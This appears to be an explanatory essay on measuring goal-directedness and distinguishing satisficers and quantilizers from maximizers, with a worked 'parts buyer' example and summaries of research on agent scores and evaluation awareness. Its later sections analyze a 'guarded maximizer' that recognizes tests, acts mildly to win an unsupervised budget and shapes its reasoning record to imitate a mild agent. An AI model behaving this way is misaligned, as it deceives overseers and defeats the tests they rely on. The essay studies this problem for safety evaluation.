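*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing a system. A device description maps inputs directly to actions, as in "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description names a goal and derives the actions from it. Physics predicts a stone's fall better than a goal of reaching the ground does. For a game-playing program, the goal of winning is the simpler description, as in Fernandez's chess example. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple.

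The method averages the predictions of many device models into one mixture and those of many agent models into another. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d),

where M_g and M_d are the probabilities that the agent and device mixtures assign to the record. Each agent model takes the best action for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. The mixture averages over goals and over all values of ε, so a system can make mistakes and still count as an agent.

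Suppose the parts buyer has chosen B on ten mornings. A device mixture that treats all ways of dividing probability among the three plans as equally likely gives this record a probability of 2/(11 × 12), or 1.5%. An agent model whose goal makes B the best plan gives it 1/11, or 9.1%. If the observer considers only that goal, the probability that the buyer is an agent is 86%. If the observer considers only the goal "more parts", every order was a mistake, and the probability falls to 0.6%. The 86% also depends on the choice of devices, and falls to 21% if the only devices are "always A", "always B" and "always C".

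Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device models use only what is in front of the triangle and which way it last moved. These inputs still allow about 280 trillion deterministic rules. Each agent model has the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The table gives minus the logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigned to a path, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

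| Path | Device | Agent | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Almost 0 |
| Turning at each wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Almost 0 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | 99.9% |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Almost 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Almost 1 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | 8% |

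The triangle that took nearly twice as many steps as necessary is even more likely to be an agent than the one that went straight to its balloon. The first triangle's balloon was hard to reach, so getting there at all was strong evidence of a goal. The probability therefore measures how sure we can be that a triangle has one of the listed goals, but it is a poor measure of how efficiently the triangle pursues that goal.

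The result for the triangle that changed direction depends on letting agents switch goals. Without switching, the agent mixture's figure is 92.1, and the device description is clearly favored. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence and call the probability subjective because it reflects the observer's background knowledge and biases.

They also describe a version that covers all computable devices and favors short programs. Like the simplicity prior on planner-reward pairs, it is less decisive than one might hope, because one short device program is an interpreter that can run any agent description. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the length of that interpreter. Penalizing slow programs weakens this effect, but the method may then favor agent descriptions too often, because it doesn't penalize the time agents spend planning.

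### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a single rival description, an agent that chooses uniformly at random. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better a soft-optimal model predicts the agent's actions. For a policy π and a utility function U,

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n))].

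Here π_β is the soft-optimal policy for U, n is the number of available actions, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions. The parameter β is 1/σ, so a large β means nearly perfect optimization and β = 0 means random choice. A negative β describes an agent that prefers low utility.

In the paper's example, a mouse can move towards cheese or away from it, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best soft-optimal model also assigns that move a probability of 80%. The average logarithm of the model's predictions is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

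MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. They also prove that an agent scores 0 for any utility it can't affect, which rules out the constant reward as an explanation of the agent's behavior.

For one morning with three plans, the maximum score is log 3, or 1.10. If the utility is 1 for B and 0 for A and C, a large enough β predicts B with near certainty, so the buyer that always chooses B scores 1.10.

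If the utility is the number of parts, any positive β makes C more likely than B, so it predicts B worse than a random guess does. The best fit is a slightly negative β, which gives A 51%, B 49% and C 0.5%. The buyer's score is log(0.486/0.333) = 0.38, which is positive only because a slight dislike of parts predicts its behavior better than chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give scores from a negative β a minus sign, which would make this one −0.38. Restricting β to zero or above would make it 0.

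The table adds a third utility, which counts parts only up to 100, and two other buyers. The quantilizer, as before, picks B on 99% of mornings and C on 1%.

| Utility of A, B and C | Always B | Quantilizer | Always C |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parts is better: 0, 100, 10,000 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.10 |
| B is best: 0, 1, 0 | 1.10 | 1.04 | 0.41 |
| Parts up to 100: 0, 100, 100 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The low score for "more parts" shows that the buyer pursued that goal weakly, if at all, on the mornings we watched, assuming plan C was available. It doesn't show that the buyer optimizes weakly in general, because the buyer may be doing everything it can to get exactly 100 parts. The score depends only on the policy, the environment and the chosen utility. A satisficer that stops at B and a maximizer that wants exactly 100 parts choose the same plan, so they get the same score for every utility.

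The last row shows that even a perfect maximizer can get a low MEG score for its own reward. If the buyer wants up to 100 parts, B and C are equally good, and the soft-optimal model can't predict which one the maximizer will take. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as a measure of the evidence for goal-directedness, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't mean an agent isn't goal-directed.

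Their experiments show the same effect. They used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where the agent gets 10 in the goal square, −10 on a cliff and −1 elsewhere, and wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. They enlarged the goal from one square to two, three and four, and scored an optimal policy each time. The scores for the true reward were 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. All four policies were optimal, but a larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

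A neural network also searched for the utility over states that best explained each policy. The scores using these utilities stayed between 32 and 35, because the optimal policies headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked as if they were strongly pursuing a smaller goal.

In another experiment, the researchers made the agent take random actions with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. At 0.1, the policy scored 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the utility that the network found. At 0.5, the scores were 0.20 and 2.9. In both cases, the choice of utility changed the score more than tenfold. A lower score did go with weaker optimization here, but only because the researchers had added the randomness themselves and knew the reward.

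### Choosing the utilities

If we don't know what the agent wants, we can take the highest score over a class of utilities, as the neural network did. But MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the class includes every utility over the agent's own actions. They avoid this by using utilities over other variables, such as states. That doesn't help with the parts buyer, because each plan delivers a different number of parts. If the utility can be any function of that number, then for each plan there is a utility that ranks it above the others, so every buyer that always picks the same plan scores 1.10.

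Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compare how likely a policy is when someone draws a reward at random and picks a near-optimal policy for it with how likely it is when someone draws the policy itself at random. In an environment with many steps, optimal policies have features that random ones often lack. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 environments with ten states and four actions, and trained a classifier to distinguish optimal policies from random ones. The most useful clue was that optimal policies chose to stay in place less often.

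The parts buyer's single choice contains no such clue. If the three plans get independent rewards from the same distribution, each is best a third of the time, and a random policy also picks each a third of the time. So the ratio is 1 for both the ordinary order and the order of 10,000 parts.

Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, grading either every token of the answer or only one or ten random tokens. They treated grading only a few tokens as a counterpart to rewards that are zero in most states. A classifier that read the models' internal activations could tell the two kinds of training apart, even on a different set of problems. This does not show that the models graded on fewer tokens pursue goals more strongly.

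*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no score of goal-directedness can be objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the score depends on which goal the observer writes down. The paper concludes that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system. That seems right, but it doesn't make the scores arbitrary, because two observers who agree on the utility and the environment will calculate the same MEG. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) treats the choice of a language for goals as a design problem. Part of the problem is working out whether the language can express the behavior of interest and when two descriptions of a goal capture the same behavior.

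### How much of its ability does a language model use?

A language-model agent usually has at least one known goal, the one in its instructions. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue that goal:

GD = (R_agent − R_random) / (R_able − R_random).

R_agent is the agent's average return, R_random is the average return of random actions, and R_able is the best average return possible for an agent with the same abilities. A score of 1 means that the agent uses its abilities fully. Suppose the parts buyer can carry out all three plans, and we tell it to get as many parts as possible. Choosing a plan at random would get 3,367 parts on average. The buyer gets 100, so its score is (100 − 3,367)/(10,000 − 3,367) = −0.49. If we instead tell it to get exactly 100 parts, its score is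 1.

To estimate ability, Everitt and colleagues split each task into smaller ones. In one task, the model builds the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block has a random error of about 10%, and the model can measure as often as it likes. In a separate test, the model only estimates the height of one block. A simulation then picks the two blocks that look tallest with errors like those the model made in that test, and the height of the tower they form sets R_able.

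They ran eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, 30 times on each task with three, four and five blocks. The other tasks were to plan two towers of equal height, to build them despite random disruptions, and to do all of this with blocks of unknown height. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, but seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring.

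The score differed from performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building towers as instructed but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan them, so it got a lower score for goal-directedness. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score measures a fairly stable trait, at least in block-building tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what it was able to build.

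This method comes closer than MEG to measuring how hard an agent tries, but it still can't identify a mild optimizer. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short. A model that measures each block once could be satisficing on height or maximizing a reward that also counts brevity. The method can also fail to detect a satisficer. If a satisficer always stops after three measurements, even when measuring is its only task, the method treats the resulting errors as the limit of its ability and gives it a score of 1, even though it never tried its best.

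An agent's goal can also change while it works, and a single score for the whole run would hide that change. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates goal drift in language-model agents that managed investments with two competing goals, lower emissions and higher profits. The longer the agents had spent on an instrumental goal, the more often the goal they stated at the end differed from the one in their instructions. Their behavior had drifted similarly.

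### Scoring an agent by its own beliefs

An agent may also score low because it is wrong about its surroundings. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such mistakes from weak pursuit of the goal. They had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids of different sizes. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal in the smallest grids and 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

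The model was easier to distract with a key. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. Someone scoring only the stated goal would see slightly weaker optimization, though part of the shortfall may come from a second goal. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

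They then trained a small neural network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activations. The probe identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were optimal in the reconstructed one. Many of the apparent failures may therefore have been reasonable moves given the model's inaccurate representation of the grid.

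The evidence for this is still modest. The reconstructed grid explains the model's mistakes better than the real grid does, but it explains the behavior as a whole slightly worse. Averaged over grid sizes, 83% of all moves were optimal in the reconstructed grid, compared with 87% in the real one. The fit improves when the reconstruction allows several possible positions for the model and the goal, but any move is then more likely to count as optimal. Changing the activations at a single layer didn't change the model's moves, so the experiments don't establish that the model uses the information the probe found.

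Reliably knowing the parts buyer's beliefs could change its score a lot. If it expects someone to block plan C and leave it with nothing, the expected numbers of parts are 0, 100 and 0. Its MEG score for "more parts" then rises from 0.38 to 1.10, although it has placed the same orders. The higher score would still not predict what it will do once nobody can block plan C. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derive theoretical limits on such predictions from behavior alone, even for an agent whose actions are known to follow from a model of the world.

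## Is mild behavior evidence of a mild optimizer?

Mild behavior is some evidence of a mild optimizer, because it rules out maximizers that would have done something extreme. It can't rule out maximizers that would also have behaved mildly, and some of these always exist. We can construct a maximizer that makes exactly the same choices as a satisficer that always searches in the same order, and one that matches a quantilizer as closely as we like.

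### A satisficer as a maximizer

Suppose the parts buyer gets offers from five suppliers and reads them in alphabetical order. It accepts the first offer of at least 100 parts. If no offer is that large, it takes the largest.

| Supplier | Parts offered | At least 100? | Utility that gives the same choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 60 | No | 1 |
| Birch | 100 | Yes | 5 |
| Cedar | 10,000 | Yes | 4 |
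| Dogwood | 500 | Yes | 3 |
| Elm | 80 | No | 2 |

A maximizer of the utility in the last column makes the same choices as this satisficer in all 26 cases where two or more of the five suppliers are open. If any satisfactory offers are available, both agents take the first of them alphabetically. Otherwise, both take the larger of the two small offers.

The same construction works for any satisficer with a fixed search order. We rank the satisfactory options by that order, place them above all the others, and rank the others by their value. The economist Mark Dean notes in his lecture slides *Search and Satisficing* (2017) that this model of satisficing makes the same predictions as utility maximization, though he leaves the proof as homework. Conversely, any maximizer's choices match those of a satisficer that considers the best options first and finds every option satisfactory.

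The factory can't tell from either label whether the buyer is safe. The maximizer in the table ranks 100 parts above 10,000, so it won't place the huge order as long as Birch is open. But if Birch closes for a day, the satisficer orders 10,000 parts from Cedar, because Cedar is next on its list.

If the search order can change from one choice to the next, satisficing fits any record of choices, because every option could be satisfactory and the agent could have considered the chosen one first each time. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, therefore conclude that final choices can't test the model without further assumptions. Even the buyer whose choices among suppliers x, y and z were circular, and so fit no ranking, could be a satisficer with a changing search order.

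An observer who controls the order of the offers can learn more. Suppose the factory shuffles the list every morning and the buyer always reads from the top. A satisficer takes the first offer of at least 100 parts on that day's list, which is sometimes Cedar's. A maximizer whose reward depends on the supplier, with no two offers tied, makes the same choice whatever the order. But a maximizer that values parts only up to 100 may take the first of several equally good offers, in which case shuffling can't distinguish it from the satisficer.

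### Stopping early to save effort

A threshold can also be the best policy when searching reduces the agent's payoff. In Dean's version of this problem, the agent knows the distribution of offer values but learns the value of a particular offer only by examining it, which reduces its payoff by k. It can always go back to an earlier offer.

If the best offer so far is worth u∗, examining another one helps only if the new offer is worth more. The agent should stop once the expected improvement is no larger than the cost, which gives the threshold

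k = ∫ (u − u∗) f(u) du, where the integral runs over values u above u∗ and f is their probability density.

The right-hand side falls as u∗ rises, so having a better offer makes further search less attractive. Dean works backwards from the last offer to show that the threshold is the same at every stage. The optimal rule is therefore to accept the first offer above u∗, or the best one if none exceeds it, as a satisficer would.

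Suppose the parts buyer's offers average 50 parts and follow an exponential distribution, in which small offers are common and large ones rare. The expected improvement over u∗ is then 50 exp(−u∗/50). At u∗ = 100 this equals 6.8, so a maximizer will have a threshold of 100 if each look is as bad for it as losing 6.8 parts.

Now the factory gives the buyer a faster computer, which cuts the cost of each look to a thousandth of what it was. The maximizer's threshold rises to about 445 parts, while a satisficer with a threshold of 100 written into its code behaves as before. The two agents placed the same orders before the upgrade, so those orders could not have shown which agent would change.

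### A quantilizer as a maximizer

Suppose clerks choose plan A on 50% of mornings, B on 45% and C on 5%, and a quantilizer draws from the top half of this distribution, ranked by number of parts. The top half consists of C's 5% and B's 45%, so the quantilizer picks B on 90% of mornings and C on 10%.

To describe this agent as a maximizer, we can give it a reward r and a penalty for departing from what clerks do. It chooses the probabilities p(a) that maximize

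Σ p(a) r(a) − Σ p(a) log [p(a)/b(a)],

where b(a) is the base probability of action a. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base distribution. The solution makes p(a) proportional to b(a) exp(r(a)), so a higher reward raises an action's probability above its base level.

Let B and C both have a reward of 0, and let A have a negative reward. The table gives the maximizer's choices as the penalty on A grows.

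| Penalty on A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 79.3% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 90.0% | 10.0% |

No finite penalty removes A completely, so the quantilizer is the limit of these maximizers. Each action's reward is the logarithm of the ratio of how often the agent takes it to how often clerks do. For the quantilizer, that ratio is 2 for both B and C. This formula works for any policy that uses only actions clerks sometimes take, so, like the log-policy reward, it is just another way of writing the policy.

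This maximizer is indifferent between 100 parts and 10,000, but the quantilizer ranks C far above B. The earlier maximizer, which has a limit on each action's probability, makes the same choices and does prefer more parts. The limit is twice the clerks' rate, so the maximizer raises C from 5% to 10%, gives B its limit of 90%, and has no probability left for A.

Removing plan C makes the two maximizers behave differently. If the clerks keep choosing A and B in the same proportions, they choose A on 52.6% of mornings and B on 47.4%. The top half contains all of B and a little of A, so the quantilizer picks A on about 5% of mornings. The maximizer with the limit does the same, while the one with an ever larger penalty on A never picks A. We could repair the second description by making the reward for A depend on whether C is available, but someone who had seen only the first menu would have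 no reason to.

### How much one ordinary order proves

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence from a mild choice. Suppose an observer tests the parts buyer and considers three kinds of agent:

- a satisficer that always stops at B;
- an open maximizer of parts, which picks C whenever it can;
- a guarded maximizer, which also wants as many parts as possible but recognizes every test and picks B in it.

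The observer gives them prior probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The buyer then chooses B.

| Agent | Prior | Probability of B in a test | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Open maximizer | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guarded maximizer | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.33 |

The choice is evidence for the satisficer, raising its probability from 0.4 to 0.67. Further orders for B, even a thousand of them, leave the probabilities at 0.67 and 0.33, because both remaining agents were certain to place them.

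The test has raised the probabilities of the guarded maximizer and the satisficer by the same factor, so the satisficer is still twice as probable. Because a guarded maximizer would also have chosen B, the order can't rule out that the buyer is one, but this is no reason to suspect that it is. An observer who began with 1% for the guarded maximizer and 59% for the satisficer would now put the guarded maximizer at 1.7%.

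More tests do help if the guarded maximizer sometimes fails to recognize a test. Suppose it misses one in ten and orders 10,000 parts when that happens. It then has only a 12% chance of ordering only B in 20 tests. If the buyer orders only B in all 20, the probability that it is a guarded maximizer falls to about 6%.

A record with no extreme choices can also count against a mild optimizer. If the quantilizer from the last example, which picks C on one morning in ten, replaces the satisficer, and the guarded maximizer again recognizes every test, the quantilizer has a 12% chance of choosing B 20 times in a row. After 20 such orders, its probability has fallen from 0.4 to about 0.2, and the guarded maximizer's has risen to 0.8. The observer should have expected about two extreme orders from a quantilizer, so seeing none favors the guarded maximizer.

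Suppose that letting the buyer order without supervision would save the factory $1 million if it keeps choosing B, but cost $10 million if it chooses C. If the probability that the buyer is a guarded maximizer is one in three, the expected loss is about $2.7 million. The factory should go ahead only if that probability is below one in eleven. With the satisficer's prior at 0.4, the guarded maximizer's prior would have to be below 0.04. Otherwise, no number of tests that the guarded maximizer always recognizes could bring its probability below one in eleven.

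### Does the difference matter?

If two descriptions of an agent predict the same behavior in every possible situation, no observation of that agent will favor one over the other. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares this to a theory that invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. The angel theory may start out less probable, but its probability relative to Einstein's theory never changes. This ambiguity is harmless in physics, but it matters to a helper that acts on someone's preferences, as it does with the negated planner-reward pair.

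A commenter on Armstrong's post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day, but perhaps only because they can't wake up without it. The commenter adds a more alarming case, in which an AI notices that people who try heroin act as though they want it, and concludes that everyone else is avoiding heroin by mistake.

Another reader objects to the contrast with physics because someone who cares about angels might act differently if they believed the angel theory, even though it predicts nothing new. The objection seems right, but few people care about those angels.

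Whether the parts buyer is a satisficer or a maximizer would matter when the factory builds a successor. The satisficer with five suppliers and the maximizer that ranks Birch first and Cedar second place the same orders on every possible list. Suppose an engineer keeps the old buyer's goal and gives the new program a perfect search. The successor orders 10,000 parts from Cedar if the old buyer was a satisficer whose goal was to get parts, but 100 from Birch if it was a maximizer with that odd ranking. The engineer can't tell from the old buyer's behavior which goal to copy, even knowing what it would have done in every situation.

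Few pairs of descriptions agree in every possible situation, including mornings when Birch is closed, when search is cheaper, and when the buyer is certain that nobody is watching. The satisficer and the guarded maximizer agree in tests but disagree elsewhere, so the difference between them matters in practice. The factory will discover it on the first morning when the guarded maximizer has a large budget and no supervisor. The factory intends to create that situation, so it is unlike the states an agent never reaches.

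An argument that a satisficer is equivalent to a maximizer with another reward therefore has to specify which choices the equivalence covers. The two descriptions agree on those choices, but if the buyer's budget, computer or supervision changes, it may not place the same orders as that maximizer would.

### Can AI systems recognize tests?

The guarded maximizer needs to know when someone is testing it, and recent AI systems can often tell. In September 2025, Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behavior, and OpenAI published experiments on models trained not to take covert actions. When the researchers varied the models' reasoning, thoughts about a possible test made covert actions less frequent (reported in Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*). Some of the training's apparent benefit may therefore have come from the models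 recognizing the tests.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best.

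These scores show what models can do when asked. They don't show how often a model, in the middle of a task, considers whether it is being tested, or whether it acts on its conclusion, and Li and colleagues don't address either question. Some of the ability may also be shallow. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* found that probes meant to detect test recognition inside a model mostly respond to the standard format of benchmark questions.

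Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, looked for a link between recognition and behavior in 37 open models. Of 15 correlations between their measures, only one was statistically significant. It was a strong correlation between how well a model spots tests and how little its behavior changes when a request is framed differently. They also sent harmful requests to 35 of the models, which complied with 18.0% of them on average. Compliance fell to 13.2% when the prompt added that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when it added that the situation was real. The models became more careful in both cases, which isn't what one would expect of agents that behave well only for graders.

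Other findings on test awareness are mixed. Heidari and colleagues report that one group found a model's stated awareness of a test had little effect on its answers, while another found that such awareness made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has noticed that nothing there has real consequences. An extreme order in an obviously artificial test would therefore be weaker evidence of an open maximizer than the Bayesian table assumes.

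Heidari and colleagues describe a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model's responses so often included statements that it was in a test.

The guarded maximizer's prior depends on how many maximizers can recognize tests and how many of those would then hold back. In the example, maximizers of parts have a total prior of 0.6. If two thirds of them could recognize every test, and half of those would then hold back, the guarded maximizer's prior is 0.6 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.2, as in the table. If only one in ten could recognize every test, its prior would be 0.03, and an order for B would raise that to only 0.07. The research of 2025 and 2026 is a good reason to raise the fraction that can recognize tests. It is much weaker evidence about the fraction that would hold back, and almost no evidence about how many systems have extreme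 goals, since a satisficer may be just as good at recognizing tests.

A guarded maximizer that can't always recognize a test may still pass, because it can choose the mild option when in doubt. Suppose ordering C brings 10,000 parts on an ordinary morning. In a test it brings none, and the factory scraps the buyer, which loses a million parts in future deliveries. The buyer then gains from choosing C only if the chance of a test is below about 1%. It will pass nearly every test, including many that it isn't sure are tests, but it will also choose B on any ordinary morning that might be a test. Frequent, convincing spot checks could therefore keep its behavior mild for years without making it a mild optimizer.

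### Watching a choice as it develops

Economists studying whether people satisfice had the same difficulty with final choices, so they collected a different kind of data. In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) asked students to choose among amounts of money written as sums, such as "four plus eight minus four". Each list had 10, 20 or 40 sums, with three or seven operations per sum. Anyone who did all the arithmetic could identify the best option, but this took effort. In an ordinary version of the task, 22 students missed the best option 38% of the time.

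In the main experiment, 76 students could change their selection as often as they liked for up to two minutes. The computer then paid them for the option they had selected at a random moment, and they learned only afterwards which moment it was. A student who had found a better sum but hadn't yet selected it risked getting the worse one, so students had an incentive to always keep the best option they had found so far selected. The sequence of selections therefore recorded how each choice developed.

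A satisficing student examines the sums one at a time and keeps the best, so each new selection should be worth more than the last. The student should also continue searching while the best sum found is below some threshold, and stop once it is above. The data broadly fitted both predictions. For 68 of the 76 students, the switches were more consistent with one-at-a-time search than at least 95% of simulated random sequences. Depending on the length of the list and the difficulty of the sums, a single threshold correctly described between 78% and 90% of decisions to stop or continue, compared with 50% for random stopping.

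The sequences also counted against two rival explanations. If students had searched for a fixed time, the sums they found would not have affected when they stopped, but students whose first sum was large stopped quickly. If they had examined every sum and made arithmetic errors, they would have switched to worse options more often than they did. The arithmetic-error model also predicted too few failures. For the longest lists of difficult sums, it predicted that students would miss the best option 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time.

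It is harder to tell whether the students were satisficers or maximizers who took the effort of searching into account. The theory of optimal search predicts a lower threshold when the sums are harder, and Caplin and colleagues found this. It also predicts that the threshold won't depend on the length of the list, but for easy sums, the estimated threshold rose from $9.54 with 10 options to $15.54 with 40. The students also didn't lower their thresholds as time passed, even though further search became less likely to affect their pay. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students used a rule of thumb that works fairly well in many settings.

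This is good evidence against a maximizer that cares only about money and effort, but it doesn't exclude all maximizers. Caplin and colleagues mention research showing that people feel more regret after choosing from a longer list, and a maximizer that wanted to avoid regret might also search longer. *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011), an eye-tracking study, found that people's stopping rule combined features of optimal search and satisficing.

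For the parts buyer, the method would record which plan the buyer would carry out at each moment if it had to stop there. A satisficer that reads the plans in order would select A, then B, and stop. An open maximizer would go on to C. A record of which offers the buyer had opened would also help. Dean points out in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (2017) that a satisficer should choose the last option it looked at unless it has looked at them all. If the buyer opened the offer for 10,000 parts, then went back and ordered 100, it isn't a satisficer that wants parts and has a threshold of 100.

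### Agents that can shape the record

The experiment worked because Caplin and colleagues could assume that students prefer more money to less. Without such an assumption, they couldn't have called any switch an improvement. An observer of the parts buyer would need a similar assumption about how it values the plans.

The students also had no reason to disguise how they searched. Someone who pretended to stop at a modest sum would have lost money and gained nothing. The guarded maximizer does have a reason, because a convincing imitation of a satisficer may get it a larger budget. It can examine all three plans, select A and then B, and stop when a satisficer would. The richer record then can't distinguish the two agents any better than the final choice can, since both would produce the same record.

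A language model's written reasoning is also a record of how a choice developed, and the model produces that record itself. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute showing that Claude Opus 4.6 recognized tests more often than its predecessor when asked afterwards (45.5% against 12.5%) but mentioned them less often unprompted (2.3% against 11.0%). The model needn't be concealing anything, since it may notice something and have no reason to write it down. But an observer can't treat silence about a test as a sign that the model hasn't noticed it.

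Heidari and colleagues compared what six open models wrote with an internal signal of whether the models recognized they were being tested. Across individual prompts, the two were almost unrelated. This doesn't establish that the written reasoning was incomplete, because the internal signal may be a poor measure of recognition. But such a weak relationship gives an observer little basis for using either one to check the other.

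The buyer can less easily shape records that it doesn't write. For example, a supplier's website can log whether the buyer opened an offer, and access to the buyer's internals might show whether it compared the plans. But a guarded maximizer that already knows what Cedar sells doesn't need to open Cedar's page, so even an accurate log may not show that it considered Cedar's offer.

The factory could also try to copy the students' incentive by carrying out some test orders, chosen at random, so that a buyer that held back to imitate a mild one would lose real parts. But a guarded maximizer may accept losing a few thousand parts today to get an unsupervised budget later. To outweigh that budget, the factory would have to offer very large orders and be prepared to deliver them, which is the outcome the tests were supposed to prevent.
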